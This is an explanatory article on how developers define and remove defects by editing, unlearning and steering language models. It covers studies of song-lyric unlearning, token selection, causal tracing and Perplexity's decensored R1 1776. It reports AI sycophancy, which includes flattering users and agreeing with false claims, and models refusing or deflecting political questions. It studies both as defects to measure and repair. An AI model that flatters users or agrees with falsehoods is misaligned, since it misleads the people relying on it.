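# Deciding what counts as a defect when editing or unlearning model behavior

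## What editing, unlearning and steering do, and what each must be told

Model editing, unlearning and activation steering are methods for changing how a trained language model behaves without retraining it from scratch. Developers use them when a model gives an outdated answer, reproduces private or copyrighted text, or has a habit that users dislike. Retraining would be the cleanest remedy, but it costs too much to repeat for every correction. To use any of these methods, a person must first decide what is wrong with the model, what to preserve, and what state the repaired model should match.

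Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters its users, for example by calling a weak essay superb or giving in when a user insists on something false. Most of the difficulties of repairing a model appear even in this case, where the behavior looks like an obvious thing to remove.

### Weights, activations and layers

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The three openly available models that Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, worked with have 28, 34 and 48 layers. Much of the arithmetic inside a layer has one simple form, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write as

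h_next = W h + b

Here W and b are weights, numbers learned in training that stay the same whatever the user types. The h's are activations, which the model recomputes for each piece of text. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant.

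A database administrator can find the row that holds a phone number and delete it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that no comparable operation exists for a model, because nobody can cleanly pick out the parameters that hold one piece of information and nothing else.

### What goes in and what comes out

Model editing starts from a fact written as a subject, a relation and an object. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Beyoncé, "latest album" and *Cowboy Carter*. The method takes a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is" and the answer the developer wants, and returns altered weights that produce that answer. Update formulas differ a good deal between methods. The new answer should also survive rewording. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou,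 Humayun and colleagues, 2026) notes that if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also put "the landmark known as the Eiffel Tower" in Rome.

An edit should leave unrelated answers unchanged, and locality is the degree to which it does. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses a simple test in which the model answers an unrelated question before and after the edit, scoring 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) calls this property "specificity" and uses "locality" to mean confining the edit to a small subset of the parameters. An edit can be local in that second sense and still change many unrelated answers.

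Unlearning takes two collections of examples, a forget set that the method should remove and a retain set that it should preserve, and produces altered weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) defend a strict definition in *Position*. The forget set is a precisely specified part of the training data, the retain set is all the rest, and the result should be indistinguishable from a model trained only on the retain set. Many researchers use the word more loosely, for suppressing a topic or a behavior. Their forget set is a sample of the unwanted material, and Triantafillou and colleagues observe that this sample may never have been in the training data. An edit supplies a replacement, whereas unlearning aims to take something away, so someone must decide separately what the model should do instead.

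Activation steering leaves the weights alone. While the model runs, the method adds a scaled direction to the activations at a chosen layer:

h' = h + a·v

To find the direction v, researchers usually run the model on two sets of prompts or replies, one that shows the behavior and one that does not, average the activations over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. The number a sets the strength. A positive value strengthens the behavior, a negative value weakens it, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

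Steering and changing weights are closely related. Xu and colleagues show that adding a·v has the same effect as replacing b with b + a·v in the layer formula above. Changing W also adds to the activations, but what it adds depends on the input. Basic steering adds the same vector whatever the user types, so a push against agreement applies even when the user is right. Across the methods Xu and colleagues compared, the ability to produce coherent, on-task text was near its best with almost no intervention and declined as the push grew in either direction.

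### A target, a list of things to protect, a reference state

One line of mathematics in Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, an editing method, shows how much has to come from outside:

minimize L_edit(θ) subject to d(L_cap(θ), L_cap(θ₀)) ≤ ε

θ stands for the weights after the edit and θ₀ for the original weights. L_edit measures error on the answers the developer wants to install. L_cap measures error on examples that stand in for the abilities worth keeping, d is a measure of distance, and ε is the loss the developer will tolerate. An algorithm can search for weights that satisfy this, but the developer must choose the edit examples and the capability examples, and decide whether the original model was a good one to stay close to. The other families require the same three choices under different names.

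| Method | Target | What to protect | Usual reference state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model editing | A fact and its new answer | Unrelated answers and general abilities | The original model, except on the edited fact and whatever follows from it |
| Unlearning | The forget set | The retain set | Strictly, a model that never trained on the forget set; in looser use, a policy on what the model may output |
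| Activation steering | Two contrasting sets of examples | Whatever other behaviors the developer measures | The unsteered model without the unwanted trait |

Suppose the chatbot's developer decides to reduce "agreeing with users". Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found at least three related behaviors: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In their example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and answers 5, which is both false agreement and praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They computed a direction for each behavior. Steering along one strongly changed that behavior and had much smaller effects on the other two. A developer who suppresses false agreement may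 therefore leave praise largely unchanged.

The target can also be too wide. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built a single direction for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by subtracting its average activations when agreeing from those when disagreeing, and then tested both sides of each topic. Steering cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took. It also cut agreement by 14% on true statements that the model had affirmed about as often before steering. The steered model was less likely to affirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. A test of only the false side would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed with the false claims even before steering.

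One study could steer false agreement separately and the other could not, most likely because they chose their examples differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted true from false agreement before they computed anything, while Buchan pooled all agreement and contrasted it with all disagreement, as is common. Layer depth may also matter, because in the first study the directions for true and false agreement almost coincided in the early layers and separated later, and Buchan steered at layer 8. But Buchan found that the two kinds of agreement were already distinguishable at that layer, and steering with the pooled direction still changed both.

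Unlearning has the same problem with scope. A forget set of a thousand flattering replies might represent insincere praise, all praise, or a friendly tone. Triantafillou and colleagues point out more generally that a partial set of examples does not uniquely specify the behavior behind it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of removing Spiderman. Removing only the copyrighted images one can identify may leave in photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything about comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue, and the human form would probably remove Spiderman along with much else.

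**The list of things to protect.** Developers often check general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Ikram and colleagues ran it alongside tests of arithmetic, science questions, instruction-following and truthfulness, and report an average loss below 1%. That is good evidence that those abilities were preserved, but it would be weak evidence that a repair for flattery had done no harm, because such a repair puts other behavior at risk. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that many visible forms of sycophancy resemble behavior people want from a chatbot, such as politeness, empathy and building rapport. A repair could therefore make a chatbot cold toward a grieving user without lowering its MMLU score.

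Researchers often measure traits of that kind with an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the first one's replies against written instructions. Ong and colleagues had a judge score every reply from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviors. Steering one behavior detectably shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. Some of those shifts may be harmless or welcome. An unwanted loss of knowledge, ability or behavior outside the target is called collateral damage.

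A common cause is entanglement, where what the developer wants removed shares representations or parameters with what the developer wants kept. Sometimes the suspect behavior is also load-bearing, meaning that something else the model does well depends on it. For example, if the chatbot confirms true statements because it has a general tendency to agree, that tendency is load-bearing, even if it is annoying in other conversations.

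*HeadEdit* (2026) reports such damage in a case that doesn't involve flattery. Some models call external tools, such as a search engine, unnecessarily. The paper's method reduced this overuse but also reduced tool calls that the task required. A rival method cut overuse sharply on a Llama model and left necessary tool use at 11.5%. Other methods kept most of the necessary calls but barely reduced the overuse, so a high retention score means little unless one also knows how much the target behavior changed.

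**The reference state.** A developer who wants to reduce flattery has to decide how much should remain. The LLM judge in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores sycophancy from 0 to 100, using anchor points chosen by the people who wrote its prompt. A score of 100 means unconditional agreement, 50 means "neutral/balanced", and 0 means the reply actively puts truth first, with frank criticism and disagreement where warranted. A developer who treats lower as better will aim for 0, while one who wants a pleasant chatbot for beginners might stop near 50. Each would consider the other's model unfinished or overdone.

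An earlier version of the chatbot could also serve as the standard, if it flattered less and had no worse faults. Strict unlearning uses a model retrained without the offending data as its standard, which fits this case poorly. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their retraining standard to behaviors for which a well-defined subset of the training data provides a meaningful comparison. Flattery may have no such subset if the habit grew out of many examples of ordinary courtesy.

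### Why the weights cannot settle what counts as a defect

The same v makes the chatbot more flattering with one sign of a and less flattering with the other, and the steering formula doesn't specify which change is the repair. Editing methods don't specify this either. Hase and colleagues note that almost all evaluations of editing methods test how well they turn true answers into false ones, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Because a method can score perfectly on such a test by making a correct model wrong, Hase and colleagues ask that benchmarks specify which errors people want to fix and which models are expected to have them.

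In the middle layers of the main model that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, a simple direction in the activations separated false agreement from true agreement almost perfectly. This does not show that a probe could find the defect unaided, because the researchers had already sorted the examples, using sums and simple facts with known answers, and the direction recovers their sorting. Few people would dispute that sorting for 18 − 12. Praise had no such answer key, and the study did not try to separate sincere praise from sycophantic praise. It therefore doesn't settle whether praise for a nervous student's first essay is sycophantic.

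Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how sycophancy is defined. They argue that better detectors cannot settle whether a borderline behavior is legitimate support or harmful reinforcement, because someone must first specify where the border is. Their proposal counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the reply moved toward it, and the move reduced the reply's truthfulness, scrutiny or appropriate correction, so warmth alone does not qualify. The rule is reasonable, but the maker of a companionship app might draw the line elsewhere.

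People who agree that flattery is bad may mean different things by it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, and that some agreement, such as cooperative dialogue, is beneficial. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) drew on dictionaries and earlier studies to identify nine preliminary facets, including uncritical evaluation, hedging, deference to authority, excitement, and both agreement and disagreement.

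## How a complaint about a model becomes a target for change

People usually complain about a model in ordinary words. A songwriter wants a chatbot to stop reciting her lyrics, or a user finds that it won't talk about Taiwan. Someone has to turn the complaint into prompts paired with new answers, a forget set (examples of what the model should unlearn), or two contrasting sets of examples. Even persona vectors, a steering method that starts from a trait named in a sentence, need contrasting examples. Whoever chooses any of this data relies on some standard of what the model ought to do.

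### Who supplies the standard

Sometimes the law makes a request for change valid. D’Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, point to the "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask a service provider to remove their personal information. But the person making the request rarely has access to the training data and so can't list the examples to delete. She may only be able to send photographs of herself that the developer never used. An artist who wants a model to forget a style is in much the same position.

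A developer can also apply its own policy, as OpenAI did when it rolled back a GPT-4o update that it judged too flattering. Unlike a deletion request, which concerns particular data, a policy can cover any output the developer dislikes. Users and governments may disagree with that policy.

Researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, whose makers fix the right answers in advance. TOFU, a common test of unlearning, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about authors invented by GPT-4. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) uses a tenth of these question-answer pairs as the forget set and the rest as the retain set. Nobody disputes what the model should forget, because the authors do not exist and their biographies should appear nowhere else. Real complaints seldom involve material this easy to separate.

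An LLM judge can choose the target as well as grade the repaired model. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 mark which words in a document were unwanted in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*. This is much cheaper than paying people, but what counts as a defect then depends on the judge's instructions and how well the judge follows them.

### From a song title to a forget set

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning*, studied requests that a model stop reproducing specific songs or books. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg. They tested six models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each request named 50 works, except the one for OLMo-3-7B, which had memorized only 38 well enough to qualify.

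To decide whether a model can reproduce a work, they slide a window along its text, ten characters at a time. Each window has a 100-character prefix x and the 100-character continuation z that follows it. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability that it continues x with exactly z is a product over the tokens of z:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

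A window is extractable if this probability is at least 0.001, or about one exact reproduction in a thousand attempts. A work qualifies for a request if at least 5% of its windows are extractable. These thresholds are part of the definition of the defect. In the works that Jha and colleagues targeted for unlearning in Llama-3.1-8B, only 599 of 8,513 windows were extractable before unlearning, and a stricter or looser cutoff would have changed which passages counted as defects.

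The request does not cover knowledge about the work, so CleanSlate includes 12,088 short factual questions, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. After a successful repair, the model should still be able to answer "cupboard under the stairs", and every work outside the request should be as extractable as before.

Deleting lyrics sites from a model's training data would not remove every copy of the lyrics to "Never Gonna Give You Up". Jha and colleagues also found them in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming answer that used them as filler text, and a restaurant review. In one training corpus, exact matches of at least five consecutive words covered 94.2% of the song, and matches of at least 25 words covered 56.4%. The matches came from at least 147 documents.

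This spread can happen quickly. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on December 31, 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of it, with some 50-word stretches appearing more than 10,000 times. Text can also be in the corpus before the song exists. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, and about a fifth of the song matched a corpus that predates its release. Another of his songs, "Drive", is newer than two of the models, so there is no copy of it for the developer to find and remove. Both models still gave high probabilities to parts of its chorus because the lines repeat almost word for word.

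Exact matching undercounts, since a change in punctuation or capitalization breaks a match. It also does not establish which document caused a model to learn a line. Still, the passages the models could recite, such as choruses and famous quotations, tended to have the most matches.

Jha and colleagues tried three automatic ways to build a forget set. Two used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, each on a different training corpus. The third looked for the longest exact matches. The team then ran SimNPO, an unlearning algorithm that lowers the probability of the forget passages and makes smaller updates as those passages become unlikely.

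Averaged over the six models, the three searches reduced the number of extractable windows in the requested songs by 20.5% to 21.6%. They reduced extractable windows slightly more, by 23.4% to 26.2%, in all the other songs, which nobody had complained about. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, losing over half of its extractable text from the other songs and at most 28.9% from the requested ones. Only OLMo-3-32B lost clearly more from the requested songs than from the others, 43.1% against 30.8% in one of the three tests.

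Poor search results could explain this, so the researchers skipped the search and gave SimNPO every window of the requested works, including the passages they would later use to test the model. Extractable text fell by 99.4% for the requested works and by 86.3% for the others.

Some models also lost general ability. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B dropped 37.6 percentage points from 64.6%, and Gemma-3-12B dropped 29.4 points. Nemotron-9B lost 23.1 points on school mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B kept most of its reasoning ability but lost 21.9 points from 34.7% on the factual questions about songs and books. OLMo-3-7B had only small losses, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

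The result also depends on the algorithm. Jha and colleagues ran two more algorithms on three of the models, using the same forget sets. UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount from a frozen copy of the model's score for each correct next token, then trains the model to imitate the adjusted copy. RMU pushes the model's activations on forget passages toward a random vector.

| Source of the forget set | Algorithm | Reduction in requested text | Reduction in other text | Average change on six ability tests |
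|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 points |
| BM25 search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 points |
| BM25 search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 points |
| The test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 points |
| The test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 points |
| The test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 points |

The same search results thus produced 10.5% forgetting with SimNPO and 98.2% with UNDIAL. Some of that gap may come from the settings, since SimNPO went through the data once and UNDIAL twice. A developer might blame the search after seeing only the SimNPO result, or think it had worked well after seeing only UNDIAL's. The RMU averages combine very different results. With the BM25 forget set, RMU suppressed 97.0% of the requested text on Llama and almost none on the other two models. UNDIAL with the test passages avoided the loss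 of reasoning, at least on average for these three models. No combination came close to suppressing only the requested works.

A copy of the song is enough to identify the target text, but not to show that a forget set is clean. A forget set is clean if, after an algorithm trains the model on it, the model stops reciting the song and otherwise changes very little. This depends on which phrases the song shares with other text, and on the model and algorithm, so one cannot judge it by reading the forget set.

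Jha and colleagues suspect that text in other works was also suppressed because songs draw on the same underlying text. The difference between songs and books fits this explanation. Songs share far more stock phrases with each other than books do, and with the test passages as the forget set, SimNPO suppressed 99.5% of the extractable text in other songs and 66.9% in other books. But the comparison is weak because a request typically included only one or two books.

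The retain set may also be responsible. It always consisted of encyclopedia text from WikiText, which kept the comparison between forget sets fair but gave the algorithms no lyrics to preserve. Training would have only slightly penalized an algorithm that made all lyrics unlikely. Adding other songs to the retain set might help considerably, but the experiment does not test that.

Some of this may not count as damage. CleanSlate treats the ability to recite other songs as something to preserve, because the request did not mention them. A developer worried about copyright might be glad to lose that ability, but would presumably still object if the chatbot became much worse at reasoning.

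### Working back from unwanted outputs

D’Angelo and colleagues define a forget set by its consequences. In their Forget-Set Identification problem, a person supplies unwanted examples, on which the model's output should change, and wanted examples, on which it should stay the same. Neither group has to come from the training data. The task is to find the training examples whose removal would bring this about:

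choose a forget set F to maximize the similarity of M and M′ on the wanted examples,
subject to |M′(u) − M(u)| ≥ T for every unwanted example u

M is the original model, and M′ is the model one would get by retraining without F. T is the smallest change that counts as forgetting. For an image classifier, any switch to a different class is enough.

Solving this exactly is impractical. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no generally fast exact method is known, and checking even one candidate F requires retraining the model. They therefore estimate the impact α(t, z) of each training example t on the model's output for each example z. Their algorithm then chooses the set of training examples with the smallest total impact on the wanted outputs, provided that the set's total impact on each unwanted output reaches a threshold.

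They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. When the unwanted images came from one class and the wanted images from the other nine, retraining without the chosen examples changed 99.9% of the unwanted predictions and kept 96.5% of the wanted ones. A simpler method, which removed the training images that looked most like the unwanted ones, changed 55.4% and kept 65.7%. As with text search in CleanSlate, similarity to the target was a poor predictor of what removal would do.

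The chosen forget set had about 19,000 images. A single class has only 6,000, so the best set the algorithm could find included many images from outside the class the complaint was about. The algorithm's advantage also shrank when the wanted and unwanted groups both included images of the same class. In that case, it changed 69.5% of the unwanted predictions and kept 91.0% of the wanted ones. On a small dataset of wine ratings, simpler methods sometimes did better.

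These classifiers are small enough that D'Angelo and colleagues could retrain them from scratch to check each answer. Jha and colleagues consider it an open challenge to estimate the impact of individual documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The definition of forgetting would also need work, because an image classifier meets the constraint equally well by switching from "cat" to "truck" or from "cat" to "dog", but a developer repairing a chatbot would care a good deal about the new answer.

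### Forgetting only some of the words

Even a correctly chosen document contains plenty of text that nobody wants the model to forget. If a forget set includes a sentence about where a private person was born, the developer wants the model to forget the name of the city but still be able to write "was born in". But most unlearning algorithms lower the probability of every token in the sentence. Several groups have tried to identify the tokens that matter, using quite different tests.

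- **What only the forget data teaches.** Wan and colleagues train two helper models, one on all the data and one on the retain set alone. They select a token if the two models give it sufficiently different probabilities, along with the two tokens on either side.
- **What a language model considers unwanted.** Besides asking ChatGPT-4, Zhou and colleagues hide each word in turn and have DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it. A word that DistilBERT guesses correctly counts as general, and the rest count as unwanted.
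- **What depends on the question.** Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, mask the nouns in a question and measure how far the probability of each answer token shifts. They combine this with a measure of the model's uncertainty.
- **What the model can lose without harm to the retain set.** Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, select a token if some setting of the weights could suppress it while still performing about as well as possible on the retain set.

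These tests can give different results. If a person's birthplace is easy to guess, DistilBERT will predict it, so the word will be classed as "general" and the private fact will stay in the model.

Yüce and colleagues express their test as a cost for each token i:

κᵢ = min over θ of [R(θ) − R* + ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓ_min]

R(θ) is the error on the retain set with weights θ, and R* is the lowest error possible. ℓᵢ measures how far the model is from having forgotten token i, and ℓ_min is its lowest possible value. A low κᵢ means the model can forget token i and still perform well on the retain set. "The" would have a high κᵢ because it appears everywhere in the retain set. Computing κᵢ for every token would take far too long, so the paper's method, ATWU, learns a score for each token while it unlearns. The paper proves that an exact version of the optimization finds the tokens to forget if they separate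 cleanly from the rest and the user knows what share of tokens to forget, but it acknowledges that tokens in natural language may separate only approximately.

Under this test, the retain set determines the target for change as well as what to preserve. Suppose a forget set about a criminal gang contains some ordinary chemistry. If the retain set has no chemistry, forgetting it will cause little measured harm, so the method may select it. The method needs no labels for individual tokens, but someone still has to think of everything worth keeping.

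Better methods of selecting which tokens to forget help modestly. On TOFU, Wan and colleagues raised a score for retained facts from 0.39, under a comparable method that forgets every token, to between 0.44 and 0.48. A rival algorithm also reached 0.48 without selecting tokens. On a benchmark of news articles, most of the damage to retained knowledge remained. The original model scored 0.55, the comparable method 0.17, and the best version with selection 0.20.

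Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they added ChatGPT-4's labels to NPO, the algorithm from which SimNPO descends. The model's score for general usefulness still fell by 74%. They found that the model was forgetting the general words in the forget set even though the algorithm no longer targeted them. Adding a separate term to preserve those words slowed the decline.

Yüce and colleagues separated the two factors more directly. They gave an algorithm the correct label for every token and scored it by how much it forgot minus how much it damaged the retain set. With plain gradient ascent, which pushes target tokens toward ever lower probability, the result was 39.5. With a loss that stops pushing once a token is unlikely enough, the same labels gave 86.2. ATWU's own learned scores gave 78.1. The "correct" labels came from Zhou and colleagues, who used a language model to produce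 their annotations, so this benchmark probably relies on a machine's judgment too. Each result comes from a single run.

### R1 1776 and a defect that developers dispute

In early 2025 Perplexity, a Californian company that runs an AI search service, set out to correct DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese reasoning model that avoided or deflected many political questions. Unlike a song's lyrics, which can be checked against a record, this fault was open to dispute, and the model's makers would not have agreed that it was one. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives a commercial reason to care, which is that a user might want to know how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price.

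*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity turned the complaint into training data for its version of the model, R1 1776. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognize text on those topics in several languages, used it to collect 40,000 prompts, and discarded any that contained personal information. It then wrote a factual answer to each prompt, with a chain of reasoning in DeepSeek's style, and fine-tuned the model on the results.

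Perplexity used the experts' list to decide which silences counted as defects, and trained the model to replace them with the written answers. The Decoder reports that Perplexity found accurate, well-reasoned answers hard to obtain and did not disclose where it got them. Outsiders can therefore check the finished model's answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, but they can't examine the standard Perplexity trained it to meet.

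Perplexity's main test used about 1,000 prompts on censored topics. Human and AI judges rated the original model as censoring around 85% of them and R1 1776 as censoring none. Claude-3.5-Sonnet censored about 5% and GPT-4o none. To check for damage, Perplexity compared the original model and R1 1776 on general knowledge, reading comprehension and two sets of mathematics problems. The largest difference was on a competition mathematics exam, where the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%. Perplexity concluded in the *R1 1776* model card that the change had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities".

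The most likely damage here would be to answers about politics, which could become less accurate or more one-sided. The four named benchmarks would not reveal this, just as MMLU would not reveal the most likely damage from a repair for flattery.

The China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, tried the free version of R1 1776 and thought the repair incomplete. It found the model's English answers on contentious topics more nuanced, but its Chinese answers had hardly changed. Asked about Taiwan in Chinese, the model still called it an inalienable part of China "since ancient times", and it dismissed reports of abuses in Xinjiang as false accusations.

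This is hard to reconcile with a score of zero censorship on a multilingual test. The two groups were probably looking for different things. Perplexity's judges rated whether a reply was evasive or sanitized, and a reply that firmly states Beijing's position is not evasive. R1 1776 had largely resolved the complaint that the model refuses to answer, but it addressed the complaint that the model repeats state propaganda much better in English than in Chinese. The China Media Project (2025) made the same criticism of other "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek that summer.

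In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) audited a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The full-precision model performed well, but a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, again produced refusals in line with Chinese censorship. Perplexity had not detected these refusals with its fixed set of questions. Many people run compressed models, so a repair that works only at full precision is fragile.

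**Critics who rejected the standard.** A personal blog post, *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), argues that Perplexity had "merely rebranded" the bias by replacing a Chinese narrative with a Western one. A user called c0rnP1ex complained on the model's download page that it was anti-China propaganda. Perplexity could have answered much of this criticism by publishing the sources of its training answers. The charge of swapping biases is also weaker for some topics than others. Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a model is more accurate if it can output that fact. The charge is stronger for Taiwan's proper political status, because facts alone will not settle that question for everyone.

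Chinese developers work to an opposite standard. Chinese law requires models to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the China Media Project notes that Chinese benchmarks include questions whose expected answers follow the Communist Party's line. R1 1776's new answers to those questions would count as errors. Global Voices (2025) reported research suggesting that Chinese models were becoming more tightly censored, a change their developers could record as an improvement.

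A developer can test for political refusals without first deciding who is right about Taiwan. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which the Oversight Board gave ten American and Chinese models identical requests for political criticism, varying only the country. The models refused 34% of the time for five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of the time for five freer ones. The researchers ran the tests from Australia, where those restrictions do not apply. A developer could use that gap as a target for repair if it accepts that a model should treat criticism of every government alike, which the governments with restrictive laws presumably would not accept.

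## Locating the parts of a model that produce a behavior

After choosing a target, a developer still has to decide which weights or activations to change. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight. Many methods instead search for the parts of the model that produce the behavior and change only those. The aim is to leave everything else unchanged. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a method that takes about 14 minutes to find the parts behind an unwanted capability in Qwen3-8B using 128 contrasting prompts, compared with about 18.5 hours to retrain the model.

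### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a method for finding the activations that carry a fact through the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
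3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer, put back the activation from the first run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The result is the tracing effect of that activation:

effect = p(Seattle | noisy prompt, restored activation) − p(Seattle | noisy prompt)

Repeating this for every token and layer maps where information about the answer is present. The map is somewhat blurred because researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once; Hase and colleagues mostly used five.

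Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the activation at each token separately. Earlier research suggested that MLPs store facts, so the editing method ROME rewrites a single MLP weight matrix. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default because the average causal tracing effect was largest in early layers. Individual facts vary a good deal, and many seem to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

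### Contrast directions and sparse features

Someone who wants to change a trait rather than a fact often starts from a contrast direction, the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of examples, which is also used in activation steering. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare a chat model's default assistant with characters it was told to play, such as a talking dog. They ran 40 neutral prompts through Gemma-3-4B-IT twice, with and without an instruction to play a character. The method gives a direction at every layer, so it does not by itself show which layer to change. The direction also includes everything else that differs between the two sets of examples, which is why Buchan's steering against agreement weakened agreement with true statements.

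Sparse autoencoders need no contrasting examples. They rest on a simple picture of activations, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write as

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Each w is a direction that stands for a feature of the text, such as "is written in French", and each f is the strength of that feature. A model can represent more features than h has dimensions if few are active at once. As a result, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a small number of learned directions at a time. Researchers also call these learned directions features, or latents.

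The autoencoder produces too many features for anyone to inspect. Danilov and colleagues used one with about 65,000 latents per layer. At layer 22, more than 26,000 were active at the tokens they studied. Filtering left 196, though different thresholds would have left a different set. The filters discarded features that rarely fired, fired equally in every setting, or depended on exact wording. An LLM judge then checked that steering with each remaining feature had a consistent effect.

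Shi and colleagues caution that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe that feature well in words. They point to autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. The way to find out whether a feature affects behavior is to change it and observe the output.

### Whether a fact's location shows where to edit it

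It seems natural to edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. If causal tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should score higher at layers where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and it was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

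ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left tracing little to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They designed one task to resemble causal tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing helped most on that task, but the layer was still a much better guide.

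Their explanation is that a model accumulates information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present, which may not be the best place to change it. They tested only short factual prompts in English, on two models that are small by current standards.

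### Unlearning tests with a known location

The 2023 result leaves open whether location is unhelpful or tracing simply finds the wrong one. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed that doubt by choosing the location themselves. They worked with the MLPs, whose output is a weighted sum of rows of weights called value vectors:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

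The v's are the value vectors, and the m's depend on the input. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on TOFU's invented authors, starting with the 90% that the models should remember. They then taught the models the remaining authors by changing only a random 10% of the value vectors. To make the models unlearn these authors, they updated either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

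The true location gave no statistically significant advantage over the random one on either model. With NPO, one of four unlearning algorithms Lee and colleagues tried, Llama scored 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 at the random one, on a scale that rewards forgetting the target while retaining the rest. They also trained the MLPs directly to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. Changing the random region worked about as well as changing the true one.

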